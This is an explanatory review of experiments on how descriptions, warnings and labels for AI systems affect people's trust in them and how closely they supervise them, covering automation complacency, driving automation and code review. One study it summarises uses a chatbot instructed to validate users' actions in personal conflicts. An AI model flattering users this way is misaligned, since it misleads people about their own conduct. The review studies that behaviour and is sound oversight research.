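People can also word an AI's recommendation negatively without saying anything about the AI itself. In *Designing Human-AI Systems*, Sánchez Olszewski (2024) recruited 750 people to act as hiring managers and decide which graduates to interview. They saw each candidate's grades, work experience and test score, and an AI's estimate of the candidate's prospects. One group saw the estimate as a probability of success (for example, 80%), another saw it as a probability of failure (20%), and a third saw both.

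The wording had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI (p = .31). This was a strict test for a framing effect, and it measured decisions instead of opinions. Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the wording mattered little because people could see the candidates' records. Earlier experiments that found such effects often gave people almost no other information.

If that explanation is right, it is encouraging for oversight, because a reviewer who opens the edited files can judge the agent by its work instead of by a colleague's derisive remark. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary lacks that evidence. But the negative wording in this experiment described the candidates, and telling a manager that Olivia has a 20% chance of failing implies nothing about whether the AI is any good.

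The experiment also varied the AI's identity. Each person got recommendations from "Maya" (shown with a photograph of a woman), a robot called "ZAX-D2", or plain "AI". ZAX-D2 is the closest example of a "clanker" in these experiments, though the experiment didn't use insulting language about it. The robot identity made no significant difference. Among the 360 people who passed both attention checks, those with Maya agreed with the recommendations about four percentage points less often than those with the plain AI. That result is weak (p = .099), and it disappeared when the analysis included all participants.

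### Why a bad description wears off

Two things seem to limit the effect of a bad description. First, people often start out with a good opinion of AI. Some participants, for example, explained to Kloft's team why an AI that had made others perform worse would help them. Second, once people use the system, what they see soon outweighs what they heard.

Experience with a system can quickly narrow a gap in expectations. Suppose one new employee hears the office agent called a clanker and expects it to get 30% of files wrong, while another expects 10%. Neither is very sure, so each gives their first guess the same weight as ten files of experience. Each then handles 90 files without noticing an error. The first employee's estimate falls to 3 errors in 100 files, or 3%, and the second's falls to 1%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to two.

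The remaining gap can still matter. In the earlier example of the customer files, checking was worthwhile if more than about 1.2% of files were wrong, so the first employee would keep checking and the second would stop. The slang would have prolonged the checking, which helps if the agent is worse than it looks and wastes time if it isn't.

An accuracy figure, unlike an insult, can correct a particular belief about a system. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly (2024)*, people could take an AI's advice when trying to detect lies. They overestimated the accuracy of the low- and medium-quality advisers, and relied on them less once they learned the true figures. The high-quality adviser was about as accurate as they had expected, and learning this did not change how much they relied on it.

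Slang is also repeated, unlike the descriptions in all of these experiments. Khadpe, Kloft and Pataranutaporn each had people read or hear a description around the start of a single session, but an employee whose team says "clanker" every day keeps hearing it while gaining experience with the agent. This repetition may keep the employee's opinion low for much longer if they take each use of the word as a new report that the agent has failed, but it adds nothing if they take the word as a habit of speech.

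Experience is also a less reliable guide to a system's quality in agent work than it was in these experiments. Khadpe's travellers could see at once whether a hotel had a spa, and ELIZA's users could see that it made no sense. An employee who doesn't open the customer files will notice no errors, whether the agent made none or eighteen. Her initial contempt for the agent will therefore fade even if its work was poor.

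## Experiments with warnings and explanations of how language models work

Someone who hears an agent called a "stochastic parrot" may take it as a warning that the agent produces text that is likely but may be wrong. Researchers have given people this warning without the insult, using banners, reminders, lessons and hedged answers. People often thought less of the system afterwards or followed its advice less, but only some of the warnings helped them tell its good answers from bad ones.

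### A label on a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, analysed data from 2,610 people who each discussed a real conflict from their life in an eight-turn live chat with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout. The mildest only identified the chatbot as AI and not human. Another added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The harshest also warned that such flattery harms people's relationships and well-being.

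The researchers measured the chatbot's influence with four questions on seven-point scales. They asked people whether they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The mildest banner had no detectable effect. This table shows the effects of the two explicit banners, in standard deviations.

| Compared with no label | Warned of flattery | Warned of flattery and harm |
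|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Even the largest of these effects, a drop of 0.18 standard deviations, is small. About 57% of the people who saw no label trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw the warning did.

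The paper's title slightly overstates the evidence about influence. People's belief that they were in the right fell almost as much as their trust in the chatbot's performance, but only the drop in trust was statistically significant. The data are compatible with the explicit labels weakening that belief by up to 0.20, which is more than the 0.15 that the researchers had decided in advance would be worthwhile. The evidence on people's intentions to repair the conflict is firmer for the harshest label, which probably raised them by no more than 0.09.

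People felt just as understood and cared for with the labels as without them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work this way, in which case a warning that changes someone's considered opinion of a chatbot would not change the chatbot's influence on them. They also suggest that people may think such warnings apply to others.

Advice about a quarrel is harder to check than most agent work because people can't look up whether they owe a friend an apology. But warnings can also fail when the advice is about facts. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier study that warned people against using AI as a source of information. They trusted AI less in general, but its specific false claims influenced their reasoning as much as before.

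### Why researchers should count good and bad advice separately

Suppose an AI gives an office 100 recommendations, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. The staff can't tell them apart and follow 80% of each kind, so they act on 64 good recommendations and 16 bad ones. If a warning lowers that rate to 60%, they act on four fewer bad recommendations but also 16 fewer good ones. With a better warning, they might still follow 64 good recommendations but only four bad ones.

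A researcher who counted only how often people followed the AI would prefer the worse warning, because it cut the total from 80 to 60 and the better one cut it only to 68. The worse warning made people more suspicious but no more discerning, like the suspicious reviewer in the signal detection example.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, avoided this mistake. They gave about 400 Americans two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time, and answered again. One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it, and another saw it followed by a reminder to verify the information. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words the model was least certain of when generating them. A fourth group got an argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported. The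 table covers only cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer.

| Form of the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 |

With the highlighting and the implicit answers, people followed less bad advice, but they seem to have followed less good advice too. The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad (p = .04). It also had the best effect on confidence, since people who saw it gained less confidence from following bad advice than from following good advice.

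This is encouraging for replacing "it's just a parrot" with "remember to check it", but the evidence is limited to two logic questions and one of many comparisons. When the same people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, the reminder made them give the advice less weight but did not make them significantly more selective, possibly because people can reread and test a logical argument but can check very little in a photograph of a jar. The reminder may also become less effective with repetition. Each participant saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that users learn to ignore a warning that appears too often.

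In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested similar reminders with 199 students in a databases class at a Canadian university in spring 2024. The students answered a question alone, then revised their answers with a GPT-4 tutor. In some groups, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to double-check them. The tutor was bad at this question, and students' average score fell by 0.1 out of 1 after they used it. Their average confidence still rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale.

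Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 of a mark, while the others lost 0.14 (p = .06), so the reminders may have helped, but the difference could be due to chance. Students who saw them also wrote longer messages to the tutor (26 words on average, against 22), perhaps because they explained their own reasoning more. The two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. The tutor misled people so often that ignoring it was usually wise, so the experiment can't show whether the reminders would also have made students less willing to accept good help.

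One student wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". Armin Ronacher, by contrast, wants users to accept the blame when a machine fails. A reminder to double-check gives this student an unwanted responsibility, which may limit how much the student checks.

Asking people to be suspicious may even do harm. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI. The researchers made the advice worse over time. Asking people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it. The reminder to verify might have worked better because it gave people an action to take rather than an attitude to adopt. But the tasks were different too, and nobody seems to have compared the two instructions directly.

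### Teaching people that a model predicts the next word

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested an explanation close in content to "stochastic parrot" on Estonian students. All 36 students, aged 18 or 19, read a short introduction to what ChatGPT is good at. Nineteen of them also read that it is "simply an extremely large statistical model" that predicts the next word, along with examples of its mistakes and advice on checking facts. All the students then solved eight maths puzzles while seeing ChatGPT's solutions, four of which were wrong.

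Students who had read only the introduction followed 81% of the correct solutions and 56% of the wrong ones. Those who had read the explanation that ChatGPT predicts words followed 63% of the correct ones and 49% of the wrong ones. The drop was significant only for correct solutions. The gap between the two rates shrank from 25 percentage points to 14, so the explanation, if anything, made students worse at telling when ChatGPT was right.

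However, there were so few students that the difference between the two declines may be due to chance. The procedure may also have counted checking as rejection. Students had to accept or reject ChatGPT's solution before they could enter their own answer, so a student might have rejected it to work the puzzle out, then reached the same answer and found that the researchers had removed it from the options. Puppart and Aru also cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. A short text can therefore help, but it is unclear what makes one work.

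*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) had people play the part of a language model in training. For about 15 minutes, they predicted the next word, imitated model answers and picked the reply that would earn a higher score. Other participants watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to get each of the 274 participants to donate to a charity, hand over money for no stated cause, or book a hotel it featured, though no real money was exchanged.

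Those who had played the model had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (p = .045), though their trust in AI fell no more than that of the people who had watched the video. A trust questionnaire alone would have missed this change in behaviour, as it would have when Chu's team called a model "basic" or "advanced". But persuasion was less common for the charity as well as for the pointless request, and Fan and colleagues accept that the training may have built general resistance rather than an ability to recognise manipulation. The training also included examples of manipulative messages, so the lesson about predicting words may not have caused the change.

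The best evidence of discernment comes from a longer lesson with practice. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Two days before the test, 76 of them attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and why they fail. They also practised judging prompts and answers and deciding what to ask next. In the test, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

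| What pupils did | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59% | 28% |

The workshop pupils were significantly less likely to accept the poor prompts, while the small difference for good prompts could be due to chance. They also distinguished more sharply between the answers to good and poor prompts, and their final scores were modestly higher. Their questionnaire answers about AI did not reliably predict any of this.

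Other differences between the groups could explain part of the result. Which classes attended the workshop depended on the school's timetable, and Clerc and colleagues had to leave out 27 workshop pupils who missed the test. A direct test of whether the workshop affected poor prompts more than good ones was also inconclusive (p = .23). The workshop combined explanation with practice, and the pupils might have done as well after two hours of practice alone, so it is impossible to tell whether knowing how a model works helped at all.

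Few evaluations of lessons on how language models work measure what people do afterwards. *LLMs Unplugged* (Swift, 2026) reports that more than 400 people have built simple language models by hand in workshops and that participants found the activities demystifying. That is a good sign for the teaching, but a person who understands word prediction can still accept incorrect output, such as an invoice with errors.

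A more specific lesson would teach people what a particular model gets wrong. Earlier attempts to do this had not made people and AI more accurate together, although *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) argues that there were error patterns to teach. In a user study, the lessons appeared to help people know when to use or avoid the model, on a task where joint accuracy had shown no benefit. This knowledge is useful for delegation because a user who knows which tasks to keep can avoid some errors without having to detect them.

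A brief lesson can apparently make people more selective about what they ask an AI to do. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, showed Australians without a university education either an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. They were then less willing than a control group to ask it riskier questions, but about as willing to ask safer ones. General contempt for AI would presumably have made them less willing to ask either kind. But the study measured intentions, and people's habits may be harder to change.

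### Ten answers at once

Users can also see a model's randomness for themselves by reading several of its answers to the same question. In an experiment by Swoopes and colleagues, 19 people at a university each considered one question. They read a single answer from GPT-4 and two sets of ten answers, one with similar passages highlighted, in an order that varied from person to person. Showing ten answers had no significant effect on trust, mental workload or how human-like the model seemed, but an experiment this small was likely to detect only a large effect.

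Interviews suggest that the lack of an overall effect was also due to people drawing opposite conclusions from the same display. One participant who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another thought a variety of answers made it look knowledgeable. When the answers agreed, one person said they wouldn't even check Google.

That last reaction is dangerous, because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. The puzzle asked which of three girls has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family, so it can't be her, and the right answer is Clarissa. Eight of the ten answers that the paper reproduces begin by naming Keira. A user who went with the majority would have been wrong, and more confident than after reading one answer. Telling people that a model is "stochastic" may similarly lead them to ask again and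 compare answers, which catches random errors but not consistent ones.

### Warnings attached to particular answers

A banner is the same for every answer, so it can't help a user choose which ones to check. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested a warning that varied from answer to answer. In the experiment, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants saw answers from a fictional search engine that was wrong half the time. In one group, half of the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

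People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the engine 75% of the time, compared with 81% for people who saw no hedges. They were also more accurate, at 73% compared with 64%. Both groups rated the engine about equally trustworthy, but those who saw the first-person hedges were less willing to use it in future. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

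An additional analysis compared answers with and without a first-person hedge, depending on whether the engine was right.

| Participants who answered correctly | Without a hedge | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| When the engine was right | 92% | 89% |
| When the engine was wrong | 44% | 52% |

The hedges lowered people's accuracy by three percentage points when the engine was right and raised it by eight when it was wrong. This is surprising because the researchers had placed the hedges at random. A hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other, so people could not have gained accuracy just by distrusting hedged answers. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to look things up. People reported using their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others.

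Random hedges would be a poor choice for a more accurate system, though. If their effects on users' accuracy stayed the same for right and wrong answers, they would improve overall accuracy only if more than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. With a system that was right 95% of the time, they would lower accuracy by about two percentage points. As systems become more accurate, warnings need to track their actual errors more closely to be worthwhile.

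### When a warning leads to better checking

The more successful warnings gave people a reason to check the AI's answers when they had a way to do so. Kim and colleagues let people search the internet, and the French pupils could question the chatbot further. People who discussed a quarrel with a flattering chatbot had no comparable way to test its verdict, and the warning mainly changed their opinion of the chatbot. This pattern is only a hypothesis because it comes from comparing very different experiments. Researchers could test it by giving the same warning to people with and without a means of checking.

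A warning is also more useful if it helps people choose what to check. Suppose the agent that edited the 600 customer files got 18 of them wrong, and the office manager has two hours, enough to open 60. If she picks them at random, she will open about two of the bad ones. But if the agent has marked 60 files as doubtful and 12 of the bad ones are among them, she can open all 12 in the same two hours. That leaves six bad files among the other 540, or about 1.1%, which is just below the rate at which checking them would be worthwhile.

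The label "stochastic parrot" doesn't help her choose which of the 600 files to check first, because it applies equally to all of them. If a colleague warned her that the agent misreads account numbers on scanned forms, she could start with those.

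## Experiments that measure how closely people watch automation

Knowing which files to open first helps the office manager only if she still pays attention when she opens them. After fifty scanned forms without an error, she may be clicking through the rest without reading them closely. Aviation researchers studied this lapse, called automation complacency, decades before people supervised AI agents. Their experiments, and later ones on cars and code, measured what people looked at, what they did and which faults they caught, so they measure vigilance more directly than a questionnaire can.

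### How people stop watching

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people do three jobs at once in a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered by hand, managed the fuel, and oversaw an automatic routine that looked for malfunctions. People had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share the routine caught stayed either high or low throughout four half-hour sessions for some people, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

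After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. The constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor, which suggests that working with a bad machine isn't enough to keep an overseer alert. If so, a team that calls its agent a "clanker" every day could also become complacent. The word stays the same however well the agent performs, so it gives nobody a reason to watch more closely on one day than another.

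People also became complacent only when they had other tasks to do. When monitoring was their only task, they caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed. Most people who use agents have other things to do, since that is usually why they delegated the work.

Not every experiment has found complacency. In 1989, researchers for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, tested people on a simulated air traffic task in which a computer helped spot possible conflicts between aircraft. The results did not support the researchers' hypothesis that people would be less alert and miss more conflicts when the computer occasionally failed than when they had no computer aid.

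Missing a failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent, either. A person doing three tasks at once has to look away from each some of the time, so a researcher needs some idea of how often they should have looked at the automation. Watching for rare faults is also tiring. During a 40-minute simulated drive in a partly automated car, people became worse at detecting hazards over time and reported high workload and stress. Contempt for the car might have made them more willing to watch it, but probably wouldn't have made watching less tiring.

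The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, that simple practice doesn't overcome it, and that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. They may be unable to prevent it altogether, but some instructions seem to reduce it, such as the verification reminder that Bo's team tested.

### Drivers who had read praise or criticism

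In one driving simulator experiment, a short introduction to a car affected where people looked and whether they crashed. Forty people took a 17-minute highway trip in a car that could drive itself but sometimes needed them to take over. Some had read an introduction intended to raise their trust in the car, and the others one intended to lower it. Between traffic situations, they had another task to do, so the researchers could see how they divided their attention.

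People who had read the trust-raising introduction looked less at the road and the instruments, and more at the other task, than people who had read the trust-lowering one. In one situation where drivers had to take over to avoid an obstacle, the trust-raising group took 1.15 seconds longer on average. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 32 metres in that time. Six people in that group hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. If the two groups were the same size, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in fifty.

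This is strong evidence that a description can change vigilance enough to matter. But the experiment compared a favourable text with an unfavourable one, so it can't show whether criticism made people safer or praise made them less safe. One result also fits badly with the others. In two harmless situations, people who had read the trust-raising text reportedly had 3.65 and 5 times higher odds of overruling the car, although one would expect drivers who trust the car to leave it alone.

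The other task may partly explain why the words had such a large effect, since a driver who thinks well of the car can work on that task instead of watching the car. In the letter-recognition experiment by Kloft and colleagues, participants had only the letters to attend to, and criticising the imaginary AI changed little. If descriptions matter more when people have other work to do, slang should affect a manager who does her email while an agent works more than one who sits and watches it. No known experiment has compared these two situations.

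### One car with two names

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes a test of a grand name and a modest one on a real highway. Researchers trained 90 drivers to use the same Cadillac, which steers and controls its speed on certain highways while the driver watches the road. Half learned to use the system under the name "AutonoDrive", from materials that emphasised what it could do. The others learned to use it under the name "DriveAssist", from materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. All of them then drove about 31 miles with a researcher in the passenger seat.

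| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Time with hands away from the wheel, soon after switching the system on | 61% | 81% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, all samples | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all samples | 54% | 70% |
| Drivers who took over five seconds to retake the wheel when the system switched off | 6% | 23% |
| Drivers who knew, after the trip, that the system doesn't respond to cars alongside | 84% | 44% |

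The branding had no significant effect on slow responses in the full report (p = .22), which counted responses as slow if they took more than four seconds, although the foundation's fact sheet presents the difference as a finding. The differences in hand and foot position were significant. However, Cadillac designed the system for hands-free driving, and a camera triggered alerts if drivers looked away from the road for several seconds. Hands in the lap were therefore a sign of confidence, but not necessarily of inattention.

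The groups also differed in many ways besides the name. In the AutonoDrive video, the driver smiled with her hands behind her head, and the narrator sounded energetic until he reached the system's limits, which he read quickly in a flat voice. In the DriveAssist video, the driver kept her hands near the wheel, and the narrator stressed the limits.

Even so, the experiment shows how emphasis can mislead people without any false statement. Both sets of materials included all the important safety information, and 88 of the 90 drivers understood that they had to pay attention and be ready to take over. But the AutonoDrive group had a worse idea of when they would need to do so. In that group, 42% thought that the name "AutonoDrive" made the system sound more capable than it was, while 11% thought the same of "DriveAssist".

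Researchers and safety advocates also worry that product names such as "autopilot" give drivers a false impression and encourage risky driving, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A field test of how marketing and branding emphasis changes usage*. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion* reports that 40% of 1,003 American drivers expected that partly automated systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist could drive the car by themselves. But the survey can't show how much of this confusion came from the names, because people also learn about such cars from advertisements, news and friends.

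### When experience corrects a description

In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers tested the effect of stated reliability figures instead of names. People did two tasks at once with the help of an automated aid that was 75% reliable. The researchers told some of them it was 90% reliable, others 75% and others 60%, then followed them for two days in one experiment and four in another.

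People who had heard the 90% figure had an accurate view of the aid after the first day, while those who had heard 60% underestimated it throughout each experiment. Yet the groups differed little in how they used it. This is evidence against the idea that disparaging an agent will make people supervise it better.

It also complicates the view that the effects of bad descriptions fade with experience. Khadpe's travellers liked the "toddler" chatbot after 15 minutes, whereas a low reliability figure still influenced people after four days of evidence against it. Perhaps people can more easily tell whether a system is pleasant to use than how often it is right. Each failure may also seem to confirm a low figure, and an aid that is 75% reliable fails often.

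The Cadillac drivers changed their minds in the other direction. Before the trip, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group that the car could avoid a collision in each of the eight situations on the questionnaire, such as a car swerving into their lane or a deer approaching the road. After the trip, the groups differed significantly in only three. The gap narrowed because the DriveAssist drivers had become significantly more confident in five of the situations, not because the AutonoDrive drivers had become more realistic. The system wasn't designed to avoid collisions.

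*Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*, an article on this experiment, reports that most of the differences between the groups' expectations persisted after the drive.

The two studies may have had such different results because only one showed people the automation's failures. Barg-Walkow and Rogers's aid was wrong often enough to disprove the claim that it was 90% reliable. The drivers saw the car work well and never saw it fail to avoid a crash, since a half-hour drive on a quiet highway is unlikely to include a deer or a swerving car. An agent's users will likewise soon stop believing in a grand name if the programs it writes keep crashing, but not if its mistakes are in customer files that nobody opens.

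### Code that people thought an AI had written

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers read code more carefully when they think an AI wrote it. They asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers had added faults to it. Some passages carried a label saying that an AI tool called CodeForgeAI had generated them. The researchers rotated the labels so that each passage was labelled for only some reviewers.

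Reviewers spent longer looking at labelled passages. They spent an extra five seconds on a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds to read, and an extra 15 seconds, or 60% more, on a more complex passage of 25 lines. The label made almost no difference to the time they spent on very short passages.

Khojah's team measured thoroughness by the length of the eye's jumps from one point to the next. Shorter jumps suggest closer reading. The label had no clear effect on jump length, and the data are compatible with anything from jumps about 7% shorter to jumps about 10% longer. Many reviewers said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that they had only read it for longer.

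That conclusion may be too harsh. Rereading a difficult passage can be thorough even if the eye makes the same jumps each time, and Khojah's team cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at buggy code also found more bugs. But the researchers didn't score whether reviewers found the faults they had planted, so we can't tell whether the extra time was useful. Reviewers may also have taken longer for reasons other than suspicion. The label was highlighted and included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen reviewers used the prompt in their review, and some looked back and forth between it and the code, which would take time no matter who wrote the code.

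Reviewers also disagreed about what an AI gets wrong. A test manager trusted AI more than people to get the logic right but expected its code to be untidy. A developer expected AI code to pass the tests and still be logically wrong, and spent about two minutes on one labelled passage. The same neutral label thus led them to look for different faults. Slang might be just as ambiguous, since people who agree that an agent is a "clanker" may have very different ideas of how it fails.

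Other studies have found that people's beliefs about who wrote a piece of code can change what they look at when reviewing it. Khojah and colleagues cite work by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers who believed a machine had written the code looked less at the code and more at its tests. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues, which used medical imaging and eye tracking and found that the perceived author affected how people reviewed code.

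### Programmers who supervise an agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on supervising agents. The researchers planted faults in a coding agent's work and recorded who found them, but they didn't vary what the agent was called. Thirty-six people who knew Python each did six short programming tasks with the agent. In two tasks its code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests didn't catch. Participants had been told that the tests covered only basic functions.

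People fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where a defect survived, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, these people did at least one check beyond the required test, but many of the checks could not have revealed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, and neither did testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero but wasn't.

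Halfway through the experiment, people learned how their first three programs had done. They then became much better at finding silent defects, although they were no more likely to check.

| Number of silent-defect tasks in which people... | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required test | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
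| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

The improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant. Practice may have caused some of the improvement, and suspicion of the researchers may have caused some too. One participant who had failed a task said they suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Counting checks alone would have missed almost all of the improvement. If slang changes supervision in a similar way, for better or worse, counting checks would miss that too.

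The time people spent on a task was a better guide to whether they caught the silent defect than the number of checks they made. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the code rather than reading it more closely. People who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, against 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking.

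Across all participants, people who fixed the defect made shorter eye movements, but this difference was no longer significant when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each person's successes with their own failures. Eye movements that don't reliably distinguish a caught fault from a missed one are weak evidence of careful review, which is another reason to be cautious about Khojah's null result for thoroughness.

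People's confidence hardly differed between defects they fixed and defects they missed. But those who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they caught. An employer could therefore learn something by asking whether an employee checked a particular job more carefully than usual, but not much by asking whether the result was right.

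### How long a failure keeps people alert

An obvious failure may make people check the next task more carefully, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious defect, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference was significant (p = .046) and fits Parasuraman's finding that people watch automation less closely when it performs steadily.

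But those 11 tasks came from only six people, and task order may have affected the results in other ways. Overall, people fixed 39% of silent defects that came before an obvious failure and 40% of those that came after one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the fading effect suggestive rather than conclusive.

If alertness does fade that fast, a word would have to affect people the way a new failure does to keep them checking. Perhaps a colleague who mutters "clanker" whenever the agent breaks something reminds the team that it can fail, but the word stops being a sign of failure if the colleague says it every time the agent comes up.

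What people treat as proof that the agent succeeded may matter as much. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers who have difficulty reviewing an agent's code sometimes take test results as a guarantee that it is correct. One of Dissanayake's participants did the same. Someone may have a very low opinion of the agent and still believe the tests, because they see the tests as separate from the agent and more reliable. In that case, insulting the agent would not stop them from treating the test results as a guarantee.

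### Watching the agent and missing the page

Close attention to an agent can also be too narrow. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a hidden charge or a misleading button. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent. This was partly because they were cautious and often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as agreeing to terms without scrolling to the end.

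However, the participants concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. A suspicious user might stop the agent even more often, which would prevent some harm but also waste some good work. It wouldn't help the user notice a better offer that the agent had passed over.

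*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed tutors for three months as they reviewed large numbers of finished AI conversations. The tutors found the work understimulating and remained unsure whether their interventions made any difference. A better interface couldn't fully solve this, because they needed to see what happened after they stepped in. Parasuraman's participants became less vigilant within half an hour, so a derisive word for AI seems unlikely to keep someone alert through weeks of reviewing.

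### From cars to agents

The driving experiments' findings about where people direct their attention are probably the ones that apply best to AI agents. Like drivers, agent users have other things to do, see the system succeed most of the time, and have to decide when it is safe to look away. It would be surprising if praise made drivers look away from the road but affected nobody who delegates office work. But the drivers read or watched detailed introductions, and the evidence from names alone is much weaker.

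The driving results apply less well to programming when the question is whether closer watching prevents more harm. A driver who is looking at the road can see a stationary obstacle and recognize the danger, but a programmer can read a line of code that ignores refunds without noticing the mistake. Even a beginner who distrusts the agent may not know what to test. In Dissanayake's experiment, advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

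Drivers also have more to lose and less time to react than an agent's user. A crash can kill a driver who fails to watch, while one of Dissanayake's participants admitted to checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes. An agent's user can often stop, reread the work and run another test, which a driver with two seconds left cannot do. An agent's mistake is comparable to a driver's only when the agent does something irreversible, such as sending a payment.

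With 3% of the office manager's customer files wrong, a two-minute check that caught nine errors in ten saved almost five minutes on average. If the errors were instead as hard to spot as the silent defects in the first round, when people fixed 28% of them, a check would save only 1.5 minutes. That is less than the two minutes it takes, so a manager who opened every file out of contempt for the agent would waste her time. At the second round's rate of 51%, the same check would save about 2.8 minutes and be worth making. Calling the agent a clanker might persuade her to open more files, but learning to recognize a wrong one would help her more.

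## Surveys of trust, and studies of stigma against AI users

Researchers usually choose the words used in experiments, but people at work have their own ways of describing an AI agent. Surveys can show whether people who describe AI unflatteringly also trust it less, but not whether the description causes the distrust. Words that insult AI's users, such as "botlicker", could affect supervision in another way, because employees can avoid the insult by hiding their use of AI.

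### What people compare AI to

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, surveyed about 1,000 Americans a month, asking for the best metaphor for how AI works. They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024, with a few months missing. Software grouped similar answers, and the team sorted the groups by hand into 20 kinds of metaphor. The most common were a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Only 57 people (0.5%) compared AI to a thief.

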